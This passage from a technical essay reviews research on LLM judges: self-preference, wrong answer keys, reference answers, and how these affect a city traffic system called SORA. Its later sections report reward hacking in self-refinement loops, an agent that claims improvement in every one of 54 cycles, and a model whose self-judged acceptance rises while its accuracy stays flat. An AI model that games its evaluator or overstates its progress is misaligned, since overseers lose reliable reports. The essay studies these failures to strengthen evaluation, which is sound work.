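The reply holds only if the error rates are right for the particular candidate, as in the earlier example of a judge that was more lenient towards one agent. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model on ground truth. If one candidate shares so many of the judge's mistakes that the judge passes 60% of that candidate's unsound proposals instead of 10%, a pass raises the probability that a proposal is sound only from 80% to about 86%.

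The new cases also have to resemble the test cases, which is much less likely when a system revises its work to satisfy the judge. People labelled the 15 texts used to test ComplianceAgent, which gave its score some outside validation, but nobody had rewritten those texts to pass. Once the agent has revised a policy up to three times in response to its own objections, the violations that remain are likely to be ones it can't recognise, and its accuracy on blatant violations is a poor guide to how often it will miss them.

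## What experiments find when a model supplies the reference or the verdict

A language model can supply the reference for an evaluation, by writing the test or the answer key, or the verdict, by rating other models' outputs. Researchers have measured bias in both roles, mostly on text such as translations, exam answers and medical advice.

SORA scores by subtraction, so any bias in the standard would directly affect its scores. Bias in the verdict is less of a concern for SORA, because writing style doesn't affect subtraction. Verdict bias matters much more for systems with a language-model judge, such as GAF-Guard and ComplianceAgent.

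### A model that writes the test

In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and a Claude Opus model translate passages from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English. They chose languages with little training data because frontier models often rate one another's translations between major languages as nearly perfect, which leaves few differences to measure. Each test had 200 passages per language, and an evaluator ranked the three translations of each passage.

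To measure bias, the researchers took a model's average rank when it ran the evaluation itself and subtracted its average rank when the other two ran it. A result of −0.5 means the model placed half a position higher in its own evaluation.

| What the model supplied | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Verdicts only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
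| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model supplied only the passages, MetricX, an automatic quality metric, scored the translations. When a model supplied only the verdicts, the passages came from FLORES-200, a human-written benchmark.

Every model did better in its own evaluation in all three setups. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues also describe the two sources of bias as additive, but the numbers don't support this well. If the biases added up, the bottom row would be about −0.43, −0.68 and −0.40. For Gemini and GPT, supplying both produced less bias than supplying the verdicts alone. This comparison is imperfect because the verdict-only row uses different passages. It is safer to conclude only that each source produces some bias by itself.

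A model's own passages could favour it because it writes text it can translate. When the models wrote each Bemba passage together with a reference translation, Gemini's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while GPT's and Claude's fell only slightly. But asking for passages alone did not reduce the average bias across Bemba and Aymara, which was −0.44 without reference translations and −0.42 with them.

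The passages from one model also resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' passages, even when the topics differed. This fits the finding that the bias was stronger for translation into English, where the model has to write the original in a language it knows poorly. Making the passages more varied removed part of the bias.

A city could have the same problem if it asked a language model to write traffic scenarios for testing its governance agent. The scenarios would probably resemble one another and suit the model that wrote them, even if someone else scored the answers.

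### Wrong answers in the key

Translations rarely have a single correct answer, so this experiment can't show what happens when the answer key is wrong. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with seven models. Each model wrote one test of mathematical reasoning and one of language understanding, both with answer keys, and all seven took every test.

Some tests are harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models. A model's self-bias is this ratio on a test it made minus the ratio on a human-made test. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with an average score on the human-made mathematics test would therefore typically score about 10% above average on its own.

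They then measured three possible causes separately.

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | The model rewords human-written questions, and the human key stays | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable topics | The model writes the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | The model writes a new key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

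Errors in the answer key account for 67% of the combined total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough, because the three parts add up to more than the self-bias measured directly. The topic measurement also uses o3-mini in place of human annotators, so it depends on another model's answers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its responses become the answer key. When it takes the test again, it repeats its 80 correct answers and 15 of its 20 mistakes, so it scores 95. A model that is always right scores 80. The less accurate model therefore ranks higher, the same reversal that shared error produces in the distance formula.

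The human-made tests are also an imperfect baseline. Some models had apparently seen the questions in training, which raises their scores on those tests and makes their self-bias look negative. Because every score is relative to the group's average, the other models then look more biased than they are.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by using several models as generators. The models pooled their topics, reworded one another's questions, and looked at one another's answers before settling the answer key. The final test gave more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined results. Across the experiments, the average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833 without any human labels. However, a mistake that all the generators made would stay in the answer key.

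### A judge that answers the question first

Some evidence supports using a model's own answer as the reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judge models on 21 tasks, including mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and creative writing. Each judge answered the questions itself and separately decided whether answers from three other models, mostly weaker ones, were correct.

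At first sight, the judges seemed to do far better on questions they could answer. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% on questions it had answered correctly and 35% on the rest. (F1 combines the share of passed answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge passed.)

Much of this gap comes from the answers being judged. When the judge gets a question wrong, the other models usually do too, so most of the answers to such questions are wrong, and the judges passed too many answers. Averaged over the tasks, each judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. In a standard setup, where the judge reasons before its verdict but has no reference, answering a question correctly was only weakly related to judging it correctly.

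Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference, and the correlation between answering and judging ability rose by 0.35 on average. The stronger correlation helps an operator predict judging ability from an ordinary exam, which is often cheaper than collecting and labelling other models' outputs. They attribute the weaker correlation without a reference mainly to judges' sensitivity to the responses they read, so having an answer in hand may also make a judge harder to sway with a fluent but wrong response.

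However, a correlation measures whether success at the two tasks goes together, and it can rise while verdicts get worse. In an invented example, a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and passes only answers that match its own. All its verdicts on those 70 questions are right. On the other 30, the candidate model gives 12 correct answers, repeats the judge's mistake nine times, and makes a different mistake nine times. The judge wrongly fails the 12 correct answers, wrongly passes the nine shared mistakes, and correctly fails the nine different mistakes.

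This judge is right 79% of the time, and the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly is 0.79. A second judge is right 80% of the time whether or not it can answer the question, so its correlation is 0. Selecting judges by correlation would favor the first, although the second is slightly more accurate. The first judge errs only where its reference is wrong, and the operator can't identify those cases without an outside answer.

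### References that people have checked

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses reference answers from outside the models it tests. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers three times. The analysis leaves out the 14% of cases on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

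Five of the models then judged answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. In the main comparison, each judge had to choose the correct answer from a pair. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
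|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
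| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Using their own answer as the reference helped all five judges when that answer was right. When it was wrong, it reduced agreement for four of them and made no difference to Phi 4, though some of these reductions are within the margin of error. When judges marked one answer at a time, a wrong reference of their own slightly reduced agreement for three judges and raised it for two. The advantage of a human reference was consistent across both formats and largest where the judge couldn't answer the question.

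A reference doesn't seem to need a human author. On the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them, with overlapping margins of error. A plausible but wrong reference was much worse than no reference. Kappa was 0.21 with a human reference that someone had altered to make it wrong, compared with 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with a reference to an unrelated question.

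This suggests an easier procedure, in which a model drafts the reference and a qualified person checks it. Skipping the check is risky. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 they used and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference at all. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical figure was lower. Human verdicts on a sample of the answers generally supported the changes.

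Ratings on a scale have a similar weakness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, without references, on responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings changed from one run to the next and clustered near the top of the scale, so they did little to separate good responses from mediocre ones.

### Judges that rank their own answers

Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own. This tendency is called self-preference. Much of the research on it goes back to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them.

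Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, looked for self-preference in medicine with much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers came in random order without the models' names.

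The study has three measures of self-preference:

- Answer Rank Bias is the average rank that the seven other judges give an answer, minus the rank that its own model gives it. A positive value means that the judge places its own answer closer to first.
- Answer Score Bias is the score that a model gives its own answer, minus the average score from the other judges, on a scale from 0 to 5.
- Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own.

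The win rate can't separate bias from quality, since the best model should win most of its comparisons even with an unbiased judge. The other two measures keep the answer fixed and change only the judge. The two average ranks in the table are derived from the published win rates and rank biases.

| Judge | Average rank it gives its own answer | Average rank from the others | Rank bias | Score bias |
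|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. These biases aren't fully comparable, because the other judges already place Opus's answers second on average. Opus could therefore raise them by only about one position, and it did so almost every time. Its bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum possible, but would be moderate for a model in the middle of the list.

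Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A strict judge can produce this result by giving all the answers low scores, but its own slightly higher ones. An operator who compared only the raw scores would conclude that Terra was biased against itself.

Removing the five criteria made little difference. The average bias on a sample of 100 questions was still 1.26 positions, so the wording of the criteria probably didn't cause it. On 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, when the judges could see which model had written each answer. Hiding the names therefore offers no real protection, presumably because the judges respond to features of the text itself. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges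 saw.

The study's main weakness is that it has no ground truth, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. Rank bias measures disagreement with the other judges. If a model correctly recommends an unusual treatment and is the only judge to rank that answer highly, its bias will be positive even though its ranking is correct. This probably doesn't explain a pattern across all eight judges, but without the physicians' verdicts nobody can say how much of the 1.22-position bias is error.

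### How much of it is self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that most reported self-preference is an artefact of how researchers measured it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had already addressed part of this problem by using tasks with verifiable answers. It found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Only the cases where a judge chose its own answer even though it was worse remained as evidence of bias.

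But those cases are mostly questions that the judge found hard. A model that can't solve a problem may not be able to tell which of two solutions is right either, and if it guesses, it will often pick its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control:

1. Find a question where the judge's answer is worse than a rival's, according to an answer key or a panel of other models.
2. Ask the judge to choose between the two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own. Repeat this with the answers in the opposite order and take the average.
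3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that is also worse than the rival's, and ask again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If a judge votes for its own inferior answer 50% of the time and for the third model's inferior answer 45% of the time, only the 5-percentage-point difference counts as self-preference.

The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

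Judges varied widely around that average. Self-preference remained statistically significant after the control in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In those 28, the judge was about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's. In many of the others, the difference fell below zero. GPT-4's figure for one set of news summaries went from 47.2% to −22.8 points, meaning it preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own. That figure comes from a re-run of the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. None of the re-run's four results showed self-preference after the control.

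The 89.6% figure matches a simple average over the 50 results that don't involve news summaries. Results that fall below zero count as reductions of more than 100%, so judges that disfavour themselves partly offset judges that favour themselves. Capping these reductions at 100% gives an average of about 85%. The paper's lay summary applies the 89.6% to "reported instances", which is hard to reconcile with about half of the results remaining significant. It is fair to say that most of the measured effect was an artefact, but not that most judges have no self-preference.

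The remaining effect was also larger in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it rose steadily through the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The 2025 study had reported that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned at length before voting, but with the control in place the results were inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

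The control also has limits. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse, so these labels may contain errors that the judge shares. Two inferior answers can also differ in quality, although the results held when the researchers matched the answers or the models more closely.

The control explains less of the medical results. An uncertain judge ranks answers partly at random, which moves weak answers up towards the middle of the list and strong ones down. This could account for the small biases of the two Qwen models, whose answers the other judges placed near the bottom. But Terra, Opus and Sol seem to favour something about their own answers. Random ranking would have moved the strong answers of Terra and Opus down, and it can't explain Sol's bias of nearly three positions, because Sol's answers were already near the middle.

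A model may favour its own answers because of its training rather than narcissism. If training rewarded long, cautious answers, the model may write them and then reward the same qualities when judging. Ansari and colleagues describe the effect as an affinity for the model's own output rather than recognition of it. They found that judges favoured the two answers from their own model family by an average of 1.27 positions, but this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show whether the affinity extends to the other model in the family.

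The part that the control removes is still a problem for an operator. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong mathematics answers 49.7% of the time, and the control subtracted the 40.3% rate at which it voted for other models' wrong answers. A judge that picks a wrong answer over a right one in 40% of such cases is unreliable whoever wrote the answers. This fits what Krumdick and colleagues found, that judges do worst on questions they can't answer themselves.

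### What carries over to numerical references

None of these experiments had a language model set a risk score between 0 and 1 and then measured how far other models' scores were from it. The effect of wrong answers in a mathematics answer key carries over most directly to SORA. The key has the same role as SORA's reference, and a candidate gains by repeating the mistakes in either. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a mathematics answer is right or wrong, whereas a reference of 0.86 is nearly right if the correct value is 0.85.

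A wrong reference also does harm here, and the harm is probably greater when the reference is a number. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges recognized a wrong reference and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges often disregarded a reference that the researchers had deliberately swapped for a different one. Subtraction always uses the reference it is given, so it applies a correct reference more dependably than a judge does, but it also applies a wrong one.

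*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps where it gives the only acceptable answer and harms where it is one of many. The evidence for harm is weaker. In one test, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. In summaries, a reference led to more correct sentences being wrongly flagged, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A vehicle count has one correct value, but a risk score has one only if the city accepts SORA's formula as the definition of risk.

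The bias from writing the test would affect numerical systems only if a model wrote the test cases. SORA's cases come from cameras and weather stations, so it avoids this bias in normal operation.

Researchers have shown self-preference only for text. The medical judges gave numerical scores, but they were rating prose. A bare number such as 0.64 has no style for a judge to favour. Self-preference may already be weaker for short answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) had three judges mark short answers in English and Kiswahili, and found none meaningfully more lenient towards models from its own provider. It didn't test whether brevity was the reason.

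SORA would become directly vulnerable to self-preference if its operators added a language model to judge the written explanations. They should then at least avoid using one of the three candidate models as the judge.

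## What happens when the evaluation repeats

A wrong reference value does the most damage when it also affects later rounds. In a system like SORA, it can do so through the trust record, the choice of which recommendations the city tries, and the corrections in the prompts.

### A trust record built on approvals

The service's history-reputation score (H) is a running average of outcomes and peer opinion. *SORA-ATMAS* doesn't specify who decides whether an outcome was a success, so the following result is conditional. Suppose that SORA counts each of its own approvals as a success, the peers always agree with one another, and the forgetting factor is 0.85. Each update then closes 15% of the remaining distance between H and 1:

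H after k updates = 1 − 0.5 × 0.85^k

H starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.78 after five updates and 0.90 after ten, although nobody outside the system has confirmed any of the reports. The result is very different if a traffic officer checks each report and records the outcome.

| Updates | SORA's approvals count as successes | Officer finds half the reports right (average) | Officer finds every report wrong |
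|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The peers agree in all three columns, and for this reason even a service that is always wrong never falls below 0.30.

Suppose a camera misses most vehicles at night, so the traffic service reports a quiet road. With perfect data and the parameters of the earlier traffic case, its first report gets a risk of 0.15 and a trust of 0.606. That is just enough for SORA to approve a routine proposal, so H starts to rise. After ten such approvals, the service's undeserved record gives a jam that the camera does detect a reference risk of 0.73 instead of 0.85. The jam then no longer counts towards a joint response across domains, which requires a risk of more than 0.80.

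Trust also affects access. Antuley and colleagues write that highly trusted agents receive full privileges, while agents with low trust get no access. A service could therefore gain wider permissions by collecting approvals.

The same loop can also lower trust. If a late message brings the new service's trust below 0.60 in its first round, SORA denies the proposal. If the denial counts as a failure, H falls to 0.47. On a quiet road, trust is then only 0.592 in the next round, even with perfect data, so SORA denies that proposal too. H keeps falling, and a service that may be entirely accurate is shut out because of one late message. If an officer checked the reports, including those behind denied proposals, later correct reports would raise H again.

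These examples use the simpler of the paper's two decision rules and assume that the winning model matches the reference. The stricter rule would restrict the first quiet-road proposal, so the upward loop would start only if SORA also counted restricted proposals as successes.

### Recommendations that nobody tries

Antuley and colleagues write that the city enacts only outputs SORA has approved. This is sensible for safety, but it means the city may never learn what a rejected recommendation would have achieved.

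A city is choosing between two models that recommend diversion routes. Model A's routes work 60% of the time and model B's 80%. The city tries each model once, then always follows the one with the higher observed success rate. There is a 12% chance that A's first route works and B's first route fails. B's observed rate is then 0, and A's can never fall that low, so the city never tries B again. Over the next 1,000 diversions, it can expect about 200 fewer successes than if it had used B. More data about A doesn't correct the mistake, because only another trial of B could change B's observed rate.

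The city could instead try the other model in 5% of cases. B would then succeed in about 40 of its 50 trials, which is usually enough to show that it is better. If the early preference was right and the other model is worse by 20 percentage points, the 50 trials would result in about ten more failed diversions. That is acceptable for traffic, but ten more failed responses to fires would be much more serious. A city could limit trials to decisions where a mistake does little harm, although what it learns there may not apply to emergencies.

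SORA's published selection rules do not include a record of each model's successes, so this exact trap would arise only if the operators added such a record or dropped two of the models after early results. The admission gate creates a version that is harder to escape. Trials among admitted models provide no information about an excluded model, and testing that model's advice in practice would mean acting on a recommendation that the city's own rules reject.

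Some of the missing information is easier to get. The agents log every model's score, so if someone records whether a jam occurred, the city can check the predictions of all three models, including the losing ones. This works only when the city's action, such as a diversion, didn't change the outcome.

### Essays that improve only for their judge

Repeated feedback can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

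*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen without any change to a model's weights. One language model played both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and this repeated for five rounds. The researchers used 23 essays written by people and four settings for how much of the history each role saw, giving 92 essay sequences each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people scored each version, and none of them saw two versions from the same sequence.

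With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Scores from a second copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time stayed close to the human scores, so the history of the exchange mattered. The gap between judge and human scores was statistically significant only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

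The study used old models and subjective essay scores, but it is an early demonstration that changing only the prompt is no protection. SORA's formula doesn't use the conversation as input, so its reference can't drift in this way. A language model that judged the written explanations could drift this way, especially if it was given the same history of corrections as the model that wrote them.

### Agents that judge their own progress

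*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied a loop closer to SORA's. An AI agent edited a website to increase signups. After each edit, an evaluator either accepted the change or restored the last accepted version. The evaluator's verdict went into the agent's next prompt, but the agent's weights never changed.

A simulation counted signups based on four features of the site: a clear signup button, page size, the number of steps, and text length. The simulation ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach, and the researchers tested this separation before every run.

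The experiment compared three evaluators. The first accepted whatever the agent reported as an improvement. The second was a stronger language model that read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, and the site started with about 33 signups.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes (of 18) | Accepted changes with no real gain | Highest signups (average) | Final signups (average) |
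|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger language model | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 8 | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its claims could not show which edits worked. In one run with the first evaluator, three edits raised signups from 33 to 104, and the next three, including a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91. The agent's reports stopped being accurate once the obvious problems were gone, so its early success was a poor guide to the later cycles.

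The stronger judge also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Park and Choi know this only because a monitor measured every proposed change, including those the judge rejected. In an ordinary deployment, the outcomes of the rejected changes would be missing.

The evaluators then received a different task, in which success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check by reading the page. The stronger judge no longer accepted any change that brought no real gain, but relying on the agent's own report still meant accepting such changes half the time. The judge had apparently struggled on the first task mainly because the files didn't show how users would respond.

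SORA could resemble either task, depending on what counts as success. A model or judge with all the inputs can check whether SORA's formulas were applied correctly. But if success means fewer jams, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and a more capable model can't find it by reading the same inputs more carefully.

Park and Choi also tested feedback without numbers. When the evaluator based on signups returned only its verdict, the final result averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also returned the signup figures. This suggests that most of the benefit came from accepting the right changes, though three runs each are too few to show that the numbers are useless. By the same logic, sending precise errors to SORA's models can't compensate for a gate that relies on a wrong reference.

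The study is a small pilot, and its percentages are based on few cases. The stronger judge's 37.5%, for example, is three of eight improvements. One of the three removed email verification, and the judge rejected this change because it would inflate unverified signups. The simulation counted the change as a gain, but a real company might well agree with the judge. The researchers also wrote the simulation, so the size of the effect depends on their choices.

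Park and Choi also changed a definition. Their original plan would have counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that measure all three evaluators had a rate of 0%. The new definition adds changes that made things worse. It is more sensible, and they disclose the revision, but the result still needs a larger test with the definition fixed in advance.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

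Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model's own judgements also change its weights. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote four answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions, then judged them without an answer key. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Each of three separate runs repeated this process for two rounds.

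Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the correct answers to the 1,319 test questions. The share of test answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. As a control, Zhou trained the same model with correct answers as the standard. The judge's overstatement stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so the standard caused the inflation, not the training method.

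A panel of three other models from different developers also accepted more wrong answers after training. The share rose from 44% to 65%, even though all three models had to accept an answer for it to pass. Using the panel's verdict as the training standard made the problem worse, because the model being trained learned to produce mistakes that all three accepted.

The possible overstatement depends on how often the model is wrong:

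overstatement = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The overstatement therefore cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time can appear up to 80 percentage points better than it is, but one that is right 90% of the time can appear at most 10 points better.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer in a short format with little reasoning. In a single run with full reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the overstatement after training was only about 9 points. The headline result is therefore a warning about tasks where a model often fails, and is weak evidence about mathematics that is easy for current models. With Google's Gemma-3-12B, the effect appeared in only three of five runs, in which acceptance rose without better accuracy.

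SORA doesn't train its models, but another of Zhou's experiments shows that selection alone can have a similar effect. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, then picked the one it judged best for each. With one solution per problem, the model's acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed the hidden tests by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap grew to about 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%, so the extra solutions mostly gave the model more chances to accept a wrong one.

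SORA chooses from only three answers and measures their distance from the reference rather than their plausibility. But it too will tend to pick an answer that shares the reference's error. It also influences the next round more directly, because its models receive the size and direction of their deviation from the reference, whereas the model in Zhou's training loop learned only which answers the judge accepted.

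One finding favours SORA's design, which computes the reference before scoring. The judge in the mathematics experiment accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and 72% when Zhou merely told it to solve the problem and reject doubtful answers. Computing a reference first helps only if the reference is sound. In the programming experiment, answering first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

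Damage from prompt corrections is easier to undo than damage from training, but deleting the corrections wouldn't be enough in SORA. Operators would also have to repair the trust record, because H carries old outcomes into later references.

### Signs of real improvement

Several signs look the same whether the models are improving or converging on a wrong standard. The table shows what an operator would typically see over many rounds.

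| What the operator measures | Real improvement | Convergence on a wrong standard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference | Falls | Falls |
| Disagreement between models | Often falls | Often falls |
| Trust record, if approvals count as successes | Rises | Rises |
| Error against independently observed outcomes | Falls | Stays flat or rises |
| Share of wrong answers that pass | Stays flat or falls | Often rises |
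| Pass rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones | Holds or grows | Often shrinks |

The first three rows need no outside information, so they can't settle the question. But an acceptance rate near 100% is a useful warning. Park and Choi describe an agent that ran for six weeks on a real web service and judged its own work. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

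The last two rows can show that a standard is failing even when the overall pass rate looks good. In one of Zhou's mathematics runs, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 65% to 91%, and the gap between the pass rates for right and wrong answers fell from 31 to 6 percentage points. About 50 wrong answers at each check would usually be enough to detect a rise that large, but detecting smaller changes would take many more.

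Operators can also measure how readily a model follows a wrong reference. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) defines a "reference-follow rate" for models that judge recorded speech as the share of cases in which the model repeats a label that the researchers supplied and know to be wrong. With four possible labels, a model choosing at random among all of them would repeat the supplied label a quarter of the time, and one choosing at random among only the three wrong labels would repeat it a third of the time.

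The paper treats the second figure as the chance rate and rescales the results so that a model that follows the wrong label at that rate scores 0 and one that always follows it scores 1. A model that follows it in 60% of cases scores 0.4. For risk scores, an operator could count how often a deliberately wrong correction moves a model away from a known answer. A high rate would mean the model's agreement with SORA is weak evidence that either is right.

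Simpler warning signs, such as answer length, depend too much on the model. In the three Gemma runs with inflated acceptance, the answers grew longer, but in the Qwen runs, the wrong answers that passed became shorter. An alarm for longer answers would have caught the problem in the Gemma runs but missed it in the Qwen runs.

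## How a reference can be made independent

A second camera could expose a wrong vehicle count but wouldn't correct a wrong formula. Traffic engineers could correct the formula but might not notice that the camera miscounts at night. Each remedy addresses only some of the ways SORA's reference comes to share errors with the models, so a city would need several of them.

### Forecasts that can fail

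SORA's risk score is a weighted sum, so it can't turn out to be wrong the way a forecast can. The city could replace the score with the probability of a specific event, such as "average speed on this stretch will fall below 15 kilometres per hour within the next hour if the city doesn't divert traffic".

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model starts at 0.60, SORA's reference is 0.85, and jams follow 55% of similar reports, here 11 of 20.

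| Forecast for all 20 reports | Squared error when a jam follows | Squared error when none follows | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (SORA's reference) | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.3375 |
| 0.60 (the model) | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2500 |
| 0.55 (the true frequency) | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 |

SORA would have corrected the model towards the worst forecast in the table. About 65 independent cases would suffice to detect the difference between 0.85 and 0.60 four times out of five. But a constant forecast of 0.50 also scores 0.25, so the model's 0.60 shows no particular skill. To do clearly better, the model would have to give higher probabilities to roads that jam than to roads that stay clear.

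If the city scored forecasts against outcomes instead of the reference, it would also have to replace SORA's mean absolute error, which would favor exaggerated forecasts. When jams follow 55% of reports, a forecast of 0.55 has an average absolute error of 0.495, while a forecast of 1 has one of 0.45. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability.

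Using outcomes makes the reference less dependent on SORA's formulas, on peer opinion and on SORA's own past approvals. It makes the reference less dependent on the camera only if another instrument records the outcome, such as the satellite positions of city buses. That instrument will also have faults. Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a physical measurement can be noisy, delayed, incomplete or only a proxy. For example, a bus in a bus lane may move freely past a jam, so its positions would not reveal the congestion.

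The main drawback is a trial period in which SORA and the models make forecasts but have no influence on traffic, because a diversion could prevent the jam they predicted. Officials still have to decide how likely a jam must be before they divert traffic, but that policy choice is at least separate from the forecast.

### Anchored samples

An anchored sample is a set of cases with known ground truth that the operator keeps out of the feedback and uses to check the reference itself. Its size depends on how much the individual errors vary and how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% confidence interval:

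number of cases = (1.96 × spread of the errors / margin)²

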